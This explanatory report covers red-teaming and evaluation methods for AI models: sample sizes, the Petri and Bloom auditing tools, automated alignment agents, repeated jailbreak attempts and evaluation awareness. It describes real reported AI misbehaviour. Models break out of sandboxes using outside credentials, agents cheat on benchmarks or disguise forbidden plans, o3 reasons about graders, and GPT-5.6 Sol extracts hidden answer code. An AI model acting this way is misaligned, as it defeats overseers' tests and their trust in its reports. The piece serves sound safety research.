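Writing four times as many variants hardly helps, because with 20 findings and this correlation, the effective sample stays below 100 however many variants the language model writes. Finding 80 more tricks helps a great deal, even if the total number of prompts stays the same. This is a strong argument for continuing to pay people to look for new tricks after a company has automated the rest of the process.

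The developer can't estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, so it would have to assume the correlation is the same as in the earlier run, in which some replies failed. The upper limit applies only to tricks like the ones the testers found, not to new kinds of trick or to a pupil who adapts each message to the chatbot's last reply.

Anthropic's influence-operations tests are also grouped, with 160 conversations from 16 scenarios. If the correlation within scenarios were also 0.2, which is only an assumption, the 160 conversations would be equivalent to about 57 independent ones. For a model that behaved appropriately in 85 per cent of conversations, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way, instead of 5.5 if all 160 were independent. A gap of a few points between two models on one subject would then be weak evidence of a real difference.

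### Held-out tests and baselines

The tutoring chatbot may also have passed because the developer used the same 20 tricks to fix it. To check this, the developer should keep some findings out of the repair work and use them only for testing. These should be whole findings rather than a few variants of each, since a chatbot trained on 40 versions of the worked-example trick has effectively been trained on the other ten. Holding back five of the 20 findings leaves 250 prompts for the final test. Their effective sample size is about 23, so even if the chatbot passed every prompt, the upper limit on its failure rate would be about 12 per cent.

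Models can also learn a test's answers by accident if published solutions end up in their training data. Anthropic reported in March 2025 that Claude had gone from solving under a quarter of one set of public hacking challenges to solving nearly all of them in less than a year. To check for this problem, Anthropic's staff wrote additional challenges of their own, and the results convinced them that the improvement was real. A private test remains useful only while its questions stay out of the training data.

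A score is easier to interpret beside a baseline. Human experts' scores help readers judge how much a model knows, and the previous model's score shows whether the danger is growing. On SecureBio's virology test, Claude went from worse than world-class experts to comfortably better than them within a year. In the same period, its scores passed those of human experts on planning how to clone DNA but stayed below theirs on interpreting scientific figures.

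Neither comparison determines how high a score is too high. Zvi complained that Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity results kept rising while the company judged them still below the next threshold, and that it had not made clear what result would have changed its mind. Without a stated cutoff, a score can show a trend but gives an executive less guidance about what to do.

### Retesting later models

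Three weeks after Fable 5.1, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did better than Opus 5 in conversations about biological weapons, but worse in conversations about influence operations and tracking and surveillance. Its results on child safety and mental health were similar to Opus 5's. A red team that started from scratch with each model would struggle to notice these changes.

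Anthropic has also expanded its tests of whether a model stays inside its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which it works. After finding that models sometimes looked for holes in the sandbox when their task was otherwise impossible, the company added some scenarios of this kind for Mythos 5.1 and wrote that it needed to look at many more. For Opus 5.5, it extended its alignment tests to impossible tasks and to scenarios based on real incidents, according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

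By November the company had more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share in which each model used files or credentials from outside:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
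| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39 per cent to 3.1 per cent is far too large to be chance. The last two models differ by about four scenarios in 1,800, so this is not good evidence that Mythos 5.2 is more careful. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's responses than in those of earlier Claude models, which makes the Mythos 5.2 result harder to apply to ordinary use.

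A developer has to update an evaluation over time, because it becomes too easy for newer models and attackers find new methods. In February 2026 Anthropic added harder safeguard tests, according to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 5 in June, it updated its tests on tracking and surveillance to reflect new threats. Each change makes the test more relevant, but new scores can no longer be compared directly with old ones.

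The solution is to run the new version on older models too. When Anthropic introduced new election tests in July, it ran them on both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Opus 5 gave fewer failed and borderline responses, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5. For Fable 5.1, the company removed two tasks from a cybersecurity test, added seven and upgraded one of the graders. It then ran the revised test on the new model and three earlier ones. According to the Fable 5.1 card, some scores for older models differ from those in previous cards because of routine updates. Anyone comparing two models should therefore take both scores from the same card.

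### Findings that resist conversion

Some findings are hard to turn into repeatable evaluations because very few people can judge the answers. Ahmad and colleagues expect that people will need more knowledge to recognise a dangerous reply as models improve. Biodefence experts who red-teamed Anthropic's models, in work published in March 2025, reached mixed conclusions. Some noticed that the model showed more knowledge of certain aspects of weapons, while others found too many critical errors in its plans for an attack to succeed. If specialists weigh knowledge and errors differently, they will write different rubrics, and an automatic grader can't resolve the disagreement.

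Secrecy makes repeatable evaluation even harder in nuclear weapons research. The US government's tests of Claude are classified, so Anthropic can't collect the prompts and run them at will. The company shared what it had learned in other fields, and the government adapted those methods to the nuclear tests.

Other expert tests are repeatable but take a lot of people's time. Anthropic sometimes runs trials that measure how much a model helps people with a task, though according to its Opus 5 card, it may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. Zvi describes a recent exercise with Mythos 5.2 in which 32 participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scientific scenarios. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic can compare these figures across models, but each new model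 requires another trial, and the score still depends partly on expert judgement.

A developer also can't simply replay a 30-message conversation to a new model, because the user's later messages respond to what the old model said. Simulated users avoid this problem, but the developer then has to check that they behave like real ones. Long tests also tend to give less precise results. On child safety, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.9 per cent of single harmful requests, with a margin of error of 0.15 points. In longer conversations, without the consumer app's instructions, it behaved appropriately 84 per cent of the time, with a margin of 6 points. The longer test exposed a weakness that the short one had almost entirely missed, but its wider margin of error made it much harder to tell whether the new model was better or worse than the last.

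Some safeguards can't appear in a single transcript. Ahmad and colleagues note that a company may enforce certain policies by monitoring accounts and acting against users, rather than through the model's replies. To test those safeguards, an evaluation would have to simulate a customer's behaviour over days or weeks.

People may also disagree about what is harmful, and a more accurate grader won't resolve this because its accuracy depends on whose labels the developer treats as correct. Suppose the tutoring chatbot replies with a complete solution to a very similar problem. One teacher calls this good teaching, and another says it gives the answer away. If they disagree about 30 of the 1,000 replies, the measured failure rate can change by three percentage points, which is most of the 4.5 per cent being measured.

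Culture can widen such disagreements. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that most of its red teaming was in English and from a US perspective. It worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority on tests in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay, using topics relevant to people there. A language model can translate an American prompt into Tamil, but a developer still needs Tamil speakers to decide whether the reply is offensive. If those speakers disagree, the developer can publish a separate score for each definition of harm, or leave the finding as a transcript for people to read.

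## How much of the probing can AI systems do?

AI systems can now do most of the probing for a failure that somebody has already described. Given a few sentences about the behaviour, they write scenarios, talk to the target model and score the results. In recent experiments they have also retrained the model to behave better. They are much less useful when nobody has thought of the failure or nobody can score it, so people still choose what to test and check whether the scores are valid.

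### The basic loop

Automated red teaming works as a loop. An attacker model writes a test, the target model responds, and a grader scores the response. The score then influences the attacker's next attempt. The attacker may read the score and try something else, or the developer can use reinforcement learning to train the attacker, making it more likely to write tests that score well.

*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes Google DeepMind's early tests of Gopher, which included the second method. The attacker was rewarded according to a classifier's score and penalised for drifting too far from its original way of writing. Testing by hand was becoming harder. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's crowdworkers had more trouble breaking models trained with human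 feedback as those models grew larger.

An attacker rewarded only for success tends to find one weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Suppose it is trying to get finished answers out of the school's tutoring chatbot (the numbers are invented). Asking for a "worked example" succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a new idea succeeds 4 per cent of the time. If each success earns one point, asking for a worked example earns 0.6 points per attempt on average and trying a new idea earns 0.04. Training therefore pushes the attacker towards the worked example until it writes little else, and the developer ends up with thousands of failures that all show the same weakness.

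One solution is to multiply success by a score between 0 and 1 for how much the attempt differs from earlier ones. Rewarding novelty alone would not help, because nonsense is also novel. Once the attacker has asked for so many worked examples that another such request scores only 0.05 for difference, that request gets 0.03 points on average. A completely new idea still gets 0.04, so the attacker does better by trying new ideas.

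OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that existing systems often repeated known attacks or produced new ones that did not work. To address this, the researchers divided the task in two. A capable language model first generated many goals for the attacker and wrote a criterion for success at each. The researchers then trained a separate attacker model, rewarding it for meeting the criterion and for differing from past attempts. In one harmless example, the goal was to get an AI to persuade its user to exercise daily. Without a separate criterion for each goal, the attacker could have ignored the goal and elicited whatever bad output was easiest to get.

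*DiveR-CT* (2024) reported that existing rewards for variety worked at first but became less effective as training continued.

### Petri explores a scenario

The tools that Anthropic released in 2025 use a general-purpose model that follows written instructions, so they need no specially trained attacker. To use one of them, *Petri* (2025), a researcher writes a *seed instruction*, usually a short paragraph describing a scenario, the tools available to the target model and what to try. An auditor model plays the user and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. If a conversation is unproductive, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for behaviours such as deceiving the user or resisting shutdown.

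In one study, Anthropic's researchers used Petri to place models in fictional companies, give them routine work, and hide evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models tried to report the company to outsiders. After reading transcripts, the researchers suspected that four factors influenced this behaviour, and they varied the scenarios to test them. Models were less likely to report when senior managers seemed uninvolved. Some tried to report a company even for dumping clean water into the ocean, which the documents described as harmless. Petri's auditor model ran the conversations, while the researchers noticed the patterns and designed the follow-up tests.

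Anthropic used Petri to recreate, in about 15 minutes, an evaluation it had spent more than an afternoon building from scratch. But when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the auditor, it confused its role with the target's about 10 per cent of the time. Auditors also used the word "curious" 233 times as often as people did in a sample of real chats, and such habits may help a target detect that it is being tested.

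Anthropic advises against reading much into Petri's absolute scores, since they depend on which scenarios are in the set. Comparisons between models are more informative. For *Petri 2.0* (2026), Anthropic added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181, and ran each one on every target with two different auditors. Three judges then scored every transcript.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see the results as neutral. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built its own version on top of Petri to simulate a coding agent working inside an AI company.

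### Bloom measures a behaviour

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description of a behaviour instead of a scenario. One model first works out what the description means and how the behaviour might appear. The tool then generates scenarios that could bring the behaviour out, plays them through with the target, and passes the transcripts to a judge. The main result is the share of conversations in which the behaviour was clearly present.

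Gupta and colleagues recommend using Petri to discover a behaviour and Bloom to measure it. Adversarial tests and evaluations are related in much the same way. However, Bloom's scenarios are designed to provoke the behaviour, so its figures, like a red team's success rate, do not measure how often a model fails in ordinary use.

The table compares the first published tests of each tool.

| | Petri (October 2025) | Bloom (December 2025) |
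|---|---|---|
| Input | Instructions for a scenario | Description of a behaviour, with optional example transcripts |
| Judging | 36 default dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10 | One main behaviour, scored from 1 to 10; 7 or more counts as present |
| Models tested | 14 | 16 |
| Tests per model | 111 seed instructions, each run by five auditors | Four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each |
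| Agreement with people | Not reported | Rank correlation of 0.86 for the best judge, on 40 transcripts |

For Petri, Anthropic reported only how well the AI judges agreed with one another and with themselves. When one judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation was usually between 0.75 and 0.85. This consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake twice. One of the judges, GPT-5, gave three OpenAI models better scores than the other judges did.

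The evidence for Bloom is better but still limited. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most closely with the human scores, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's, with a correlation of 0.75. With so few transcripts, the true correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be between about 0.74 and 0.93. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably improved both models' results.

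A rank correlation shows whether the judge puts transcripts in the same order as people do, but not whether its scores are too high or too low. A judge that gave a 7 to every transcript that deserved a 5 could keep the same order and still greatly inflate the measured rate. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high. Opus 4.1 and the human labellers agreed most consistently at the two extremes. Some of the large disagreements involved very technical transcripts, where a developer might most want help from an automatic judge.

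In another check, the researchers instructed ten models to behave oddly, for example by flattering users or defending inanimate objects. Bloom distinguished nine of them from the same models without the instructions. The exception was a model told to promote itself, and the transcripts showed that the ordinary version already promoted itself about as often.

The choice of tester also affects the result. One of the odd models became more and more cheerful during a conversation. It scored only about one point higher than the ordinary model when GPT-5 ran the conversations, but about six points higher with other testers. A low score from Bloom can therefore mean that the tester did not draw out the behaviour well.

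### From finding failures to fixing them

Once a model can produce failures on demand, a developer can use them for training. In 2024 Anthropic described a cycle in which one model generated attacks and the company fine-tuned another to resist them. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) gave more of this work to an AI agent, which reduced failures such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help.

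A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

Five agents worked on each problem in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose questions the agents never saw. The agents shared their results and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

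Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to a perfect score of 1. The researchers combined the results from the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and then takes a root. A method that made no progress on one benchmark therefore scored zero overall.

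The agents made progress on all ten problems, closing 96 per cent of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) but only 26 per cent for sycophancy. For every problem, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and tests with Petri showed better behaviour in almost every comparison. Chen and colleagues found that the improvement did not generalise when the agents worked on only one benchmark, so somebody has to choose a varied set of tests before the agents start.

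The repairs may have made the model worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, but the methods passed because each fall was within the margin of error for a test of 200 prompts. A fall in every case is harder to attribute to chance. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their check can rule out a collapse in ability but not a smaller loss.

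With these tools, a developer can find a failure with Petri, measure it with Bloom, have agents look for a repair, and test the repaired model with Petri again. This could turn months of separate projects into days, but it also makes it easier to use the same test for both repair and assessment. In the main experiments, the researchers avoided this by keeping Petri out of the agents' search. They could not do so in a smaller trial, where Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the agent had closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Petri provided the score the agent was trying to raise, so the result is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

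### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people for ideas. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas covering seven of the problems. The team implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

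The contest favoured the agents. The people could not see a score and improve their ideas, while the agents tried about 150 methods for each problem. The highest of 150 noisy scores is also likely to overstate how good that method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved a score by 3 points (an invented figure), the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues mention both limitations, and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better with more time and resources.

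In its summary of the study, Anthropic reported that, for deception, the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across several runs, compared with an average of 20 per cent for ideas from six human researchers. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first averages only the winning methods and the second averages all the human ideas. The agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one.

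The study's results support automation more strongly on cost. One agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour, or $1,200 for eight hours' work. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the hardware for training, and could test well over a hundred methods. That is a great advantage when a program can score the methods.

The agents also didn't seem to need help with ideas for solving the problem. People had chosen the problem and the benchmarks, but when the agents started from a human researcher's proposal in 30 further runs, they did about as well as in 30 runs without one.

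The agents also tried to cheat. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the flagged methods became a reported result. The monitor, like the agents, was Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have missed some of the same things they did. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the model still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but the company does not assume that future models will.

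### What people still do

People still decide which dangers deserve attention. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, though good at varying one that a person had written. When its staff expanded Petri's collection of scenarios, they spent most of their time brainstorming, drawing on real incidents, other research and conversations with colleagues. Models may get better at this, since Bloom can already write scenarios from a short description. But a threat model also depends on facts about the world, which a developer would want people to check even if an AI system proposed them.

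Staff also have to check the graders and the tests. Before accepting a benchmark, Chen and colleagues read about 25 of its questions and 25 model responses. This is little work compared with 1,601 automated attempts, but a flawed benchmark would have misdirected every attempt that used it.

Specialist subjects require more human time. Gupta and colleagues warn that Bloom is poorly suited to checking whether code works or whether a difficult mathematical solution is correct. Petri's auditor may also be poor at simulating complex software or a field that requires expert knowledge. A biologist, for example, may still have to decide whether a laboratory procedure would work.

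The hardest task to automate is looking for problems that no benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues point out that new or very rare failures have no benchmarks, so their agents have no score to improve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) introduced an earlier study, published in April, in which agents worked on methods for supervising stronger models. Anthropic concluded from the study that the main bottleneck in alignment research was shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations.

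*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that automating work that only human judgement can grade could produce safety assessments that are confidently wrong. If agents learn to satisfy human reviewers, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents that share training data or underlying models may also make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten agents could be much weaker evidence than agreement among ten independent people.

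## What do fixed evaluations miss?

A fixed evaluation gives every model the same tasks and a set number of attempts, while an attacker can keep trying for weeks and change methods whenever one fails. An evaluation can also stop measuring what its designers intended if a model recognises the test, cheats on it or can easily solve every task. Companies therefore still need people to test models without a script, and some of them should look for flaws in the evaluations themselves.

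### Persistent attackers

Suppose a model refuses a forbidden request 99.7 per cent of the time. Someone who sends the request 1,000 times still has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one harmful answer, provided the attempts are independent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Here (1 − p)^k, the chance that every attempt fails, is about 5 per cent.

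| Success rate per attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.03% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

If a developer makes each attempt ten times less likely to succeed, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts. That is little extra work if a program sends them automatically.

Published comparisons of attacks sometimes overlook the number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier comparison of two jailbreak methods on Llama 2, an older model from Meta. One method succeeded on 89 per cent of harmful requests and the other on 31 per cent, but the first had 392 attempts at each request and the second had only one. Over 392 attempts, even an attack that works 1 per cent of the time succeeds at least once in 98 per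 cent of cases.

The researchers then sent 160 prompts from another study to a smaller version of Llama 2 without any jailbreak, and collected 50 replies to each at a setting that makes the output more random. For 83 per cent of the prompts, at least one reply counted as harmful. The other study had reported 31 per cent for single replies and 88 per cent for its best jailbreak. It used a different grader, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but repeating the prompt seems to have worked nearly as well as the best jailbreak.

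A single-attempt score also doesn't show how a model's failures are spread across requests. Two models might each answer 20 of 100 forbidden requests on the first try. The first always answers the same 20 and refuses the other 80, while the second has a 20 per cent chance of answering any request on each try. After 49 tries at each request, an attacker still has only 20 answers from the first model but almost certainly has all 100 from the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they made Llama 2's replies more random. The single-attempt success rate stayed at around 20 per cent except at the highest settings, while the rate after 49 attempts rose.

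Real attackers may do better than the formula predicts because they learn. Suppose an attacker starts with a 0.3 per cent chance of success per attempt, and this chance doubles after every 100 failures as they discover what the model tolerates (the doubling rate is invented for illustration). After 400 attempts, they have a 99 per cent chance of at least one success, compared with 70 per cent for someone who learns nothing. People who adapt their approach over a long conversation can also defeat defences that stop nearly all automated single-message attacks. But a company may notice an account that sends hundreds of similar requests and close it, which the formula ignores, as does any evaluation that tests the model without account monitoring.

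Ordinary use involves even more queries than an attack does. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest probability they find rises predictably as they test more queries, so they can forecast failures for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. This method extends a fixed test considerably, but it doesn't cover kinds of attack missing from the sample.

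### Microsoft's experience with 100 products

By January 2025, Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 generative AI products and concluded that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking. A red team can find unexpected harms and examine the particular product where a harm would occur.

Microsoft's team describes its findings in terms of the whole system under test, the person the testers imitate, and the methods they use. That person can be a scammer or an ordinary chatbot user with no bad intentions. A benchmark of hostile prompts would probably miss a failure that only the ordinary user runs into.

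These practitioners' accounts can't show how many of their findings a good benchmark would also have caught. Chouldechova and her colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, support the distinction on statistical grounds. They object to turning red-team findings into success rates and then comparing rates that mean different things.

### Models that recognise the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, measured how it changed in OpenAI's o3 model during a stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. OpenAI reports in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that the share of responses to alignment tests in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent.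 The training included no alignment tests. In capability tests, the figure stayed at zero.

The researchers also tracked a broader behaviour they call metagaming, which is reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored. It increased in both kinds of test, and it rose similarly in more recent training runs at OpenAI. In one scenario, the researchers told the model that scoring *above* a certain threshold would prevent its release. The model reasoned about the evaluation more often as training progressed in this version, but not in one where scoring *below* the threshold would prevent release. A developer that tried only the second version would have missed the increase.

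It is less clear how much recognition affects behaviour. OpenAI reports that it influenced how often the released o3 misbehaved in tests. But in several scenarios, the misbehaviour rate stayed high throughout the training stage while metagaming increased, so the model was not simply behaving well whenever it suspected a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a model an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the tests.

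A fall in visible awareness can be just as hard to interpret. In one scenario that pushed the model to falsify a log, metagaming appeared in 54.9 per cent of responses and misbehaviour in 95.2 per cent late in the ability training. For the released o3, the figures were 2.7 and 0.7 per cent. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader. In March 2026 OpenAI was still working on a way to distinguish these explanations.

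Newer models are better at spotting tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, which is roughly the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. These scores do not measure whether a model would notice a test without being asked, or change its behaviour if it did.

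### GPT-5.6 Sol and the treatment of cheating

METR's best-known measure is the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR tried to measure it for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and published the results in *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol* (June 2026). With METR's standard testing software, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it submitted interim work containing an exploit that revealed information about the hidden tests.

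The result then depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success is misleading, because finding a flaw in the test takes a different skill from the one the task was supposed to measure. Discarding such attempts left METR without data on several of the long tasks it most needed.

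METR nevertheless concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. As with GPT-5, OpenAI reviewed the report before publication, and METR wrote that the review had not changed its conclusions.

METR found it encouraging that the cheating was fairly obvious and that OpenAI had detected and reported similar incidents, because this suggested the company would probably notice more serious problems too. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to avoid detection. An evaluation that recorded only the rate of misbehaviour would show an improvement whether the model behaved better or had learned to hide its misbehaviour.

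### Tests that models outgrow

A test is *saturated* when the best models solve almost everything in it, so it can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. METR's time horizon ran into this problem even without widespread cheating. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks a model can do and others it can't in order to find the limit of the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein, who works at METR, called the measurement "extremely noisy".

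Very few tasks were long enough to help, with only 5 of the 228 taking people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. Opus 4.6 appeared to have twice the time horizon of a model released two months earlier. Lee pointed out that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the measurement had become unreliable.

METR returned to the problem in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. One open-ended task was to design new AI evaluations,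 and METR's staff reportedly found none of the models' designs useful. If that account is right, people will have to write most of the tests that replace the saturated ones.

Harder tasks of the same kind would solve only part of the problem. Lee observes that benchmarks mostly use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. At work, people often have to decide what needs doing, deal with colleagues, and change their goals halfway through. They may also disagree about whether the result is good. A developer can learn a lot by watching a model do such work, but will find it difficult to express those findings as a score.

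### The case for fixed evaluations

METR could not have spotted most of these problems without fixed evaluations. It knew that Opus 4.6 looked unusual because it had measured earlier models on the same scale. When cheating spoiled its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, it could still use other benchmarks and a long-term trend.

Such a trend can support a judgement about risk when the tasks are suitable. In *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. This was in line with earlier progress, which a set of striking transcripts would not have shown. METR judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement, partly because its design and training had not changed in ways that mattered for the risks METR was studying.

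Fixed measures also provided evidence for METR's November finding that Anthropic's progress had accelerated. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). But 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that the finding applies to the kinds of task that are easy to measure.

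Developers also need to repeat tests to find out whether a repair has worked. VentureBeat reports that outside testers' attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 89 per cent of the time at first and less than 1 per cent within two weeks of patching. Running the tests again after each update would show whether the repair had lasted.

Open-ended probing also has limits. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends* (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, and found that success depended on the gap in general ability between them. It forecasts that any attacker whose ability stays fixed, including a human, will become less effective as models improve. If so, a human red team's failure to break a future model would be weak evidence that the model could resist attackers helped by a capable AI system. Feffer and colleagues argue that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security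 theater", and call for a broader set of evaluation tools.

### Red teaming the evaluation

A developer can use adversarial testing to check an evaluation before relying on it. The testers try to show that the score is wrong, for instance because the elicitation was weak, the answers had leaked or the grader was faulty.

Testers check for weak elicitation by trying to raise a low score with better prompts, more attempts or better tools. Li and colleagues did this with an earlier test of evaluation awareness, which asked every model the same five questions. Its designers had chosen those questions for their performance and cost on GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best questions for each model, then checked the choice on transcripts they had held back. They found that using a fixed set of questions could underestimate a model's AUROC by up to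 0.08. The best and worst of their 12 models differed by only 0.13, so poor elicitation could easily have changed the ranking.

Li and colleagues also found a fault in the real conversations used for comparison. All the models tended to judge these conversations more lifelike when a Claude model had written the replies than when a GPT or Gemini model had. Which model wrote the replies explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in the ratings, when in a sound test it would explain none. Replacing the last few replies with new ones did not remove the effect. They therefore recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the model being tested.

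Answers can leak through a model's training data, which is why Anthropic and OpenAI have written fresh cybersecurity tasks to check high scores. They can also leak through the test environment, as they did with GPT-5.6 Sol. A tester can look for such leaks by trying to get a high score without doing the task, for example by searching for answer files or the code that marks the work. A tester can also remove information that an honest solution would need. If the model still answers correctly, it is probably getting the answer from somewhere else. Testers should also look for ways out of the environment, since models in some 2026 evaluations reached real companies' systems. METR says that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so one clean run under one set of instructions is not very reassuring.

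A grader can distort a comparison between two models even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time and a grader that is 80 per cent accurate on each. Suppose it grades 100 replies from each system, half of them harmful. It might catch 38 of the first system's harmful replies and wrongly flag 8 harmless ones, giving a measured failure rate of 46 per cent. For the second system, it might catch 45 and wrongly flag 15, giving a rate of 60 per cent. The grader is right about 80 replies in each case, but the measured failure rates differ by 14 percentage points even though the systems are equally unsafe.

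The prompts may also be faulty. In the set of 160 "harmful" prompts, Chouldechova and colleagues found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They also compared the ten prompts about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy. Answering one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. The benchmark would have counted an answer to any of the ten as a successful attack.

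## What did the testing incidents of 2026 show about how the work is run?

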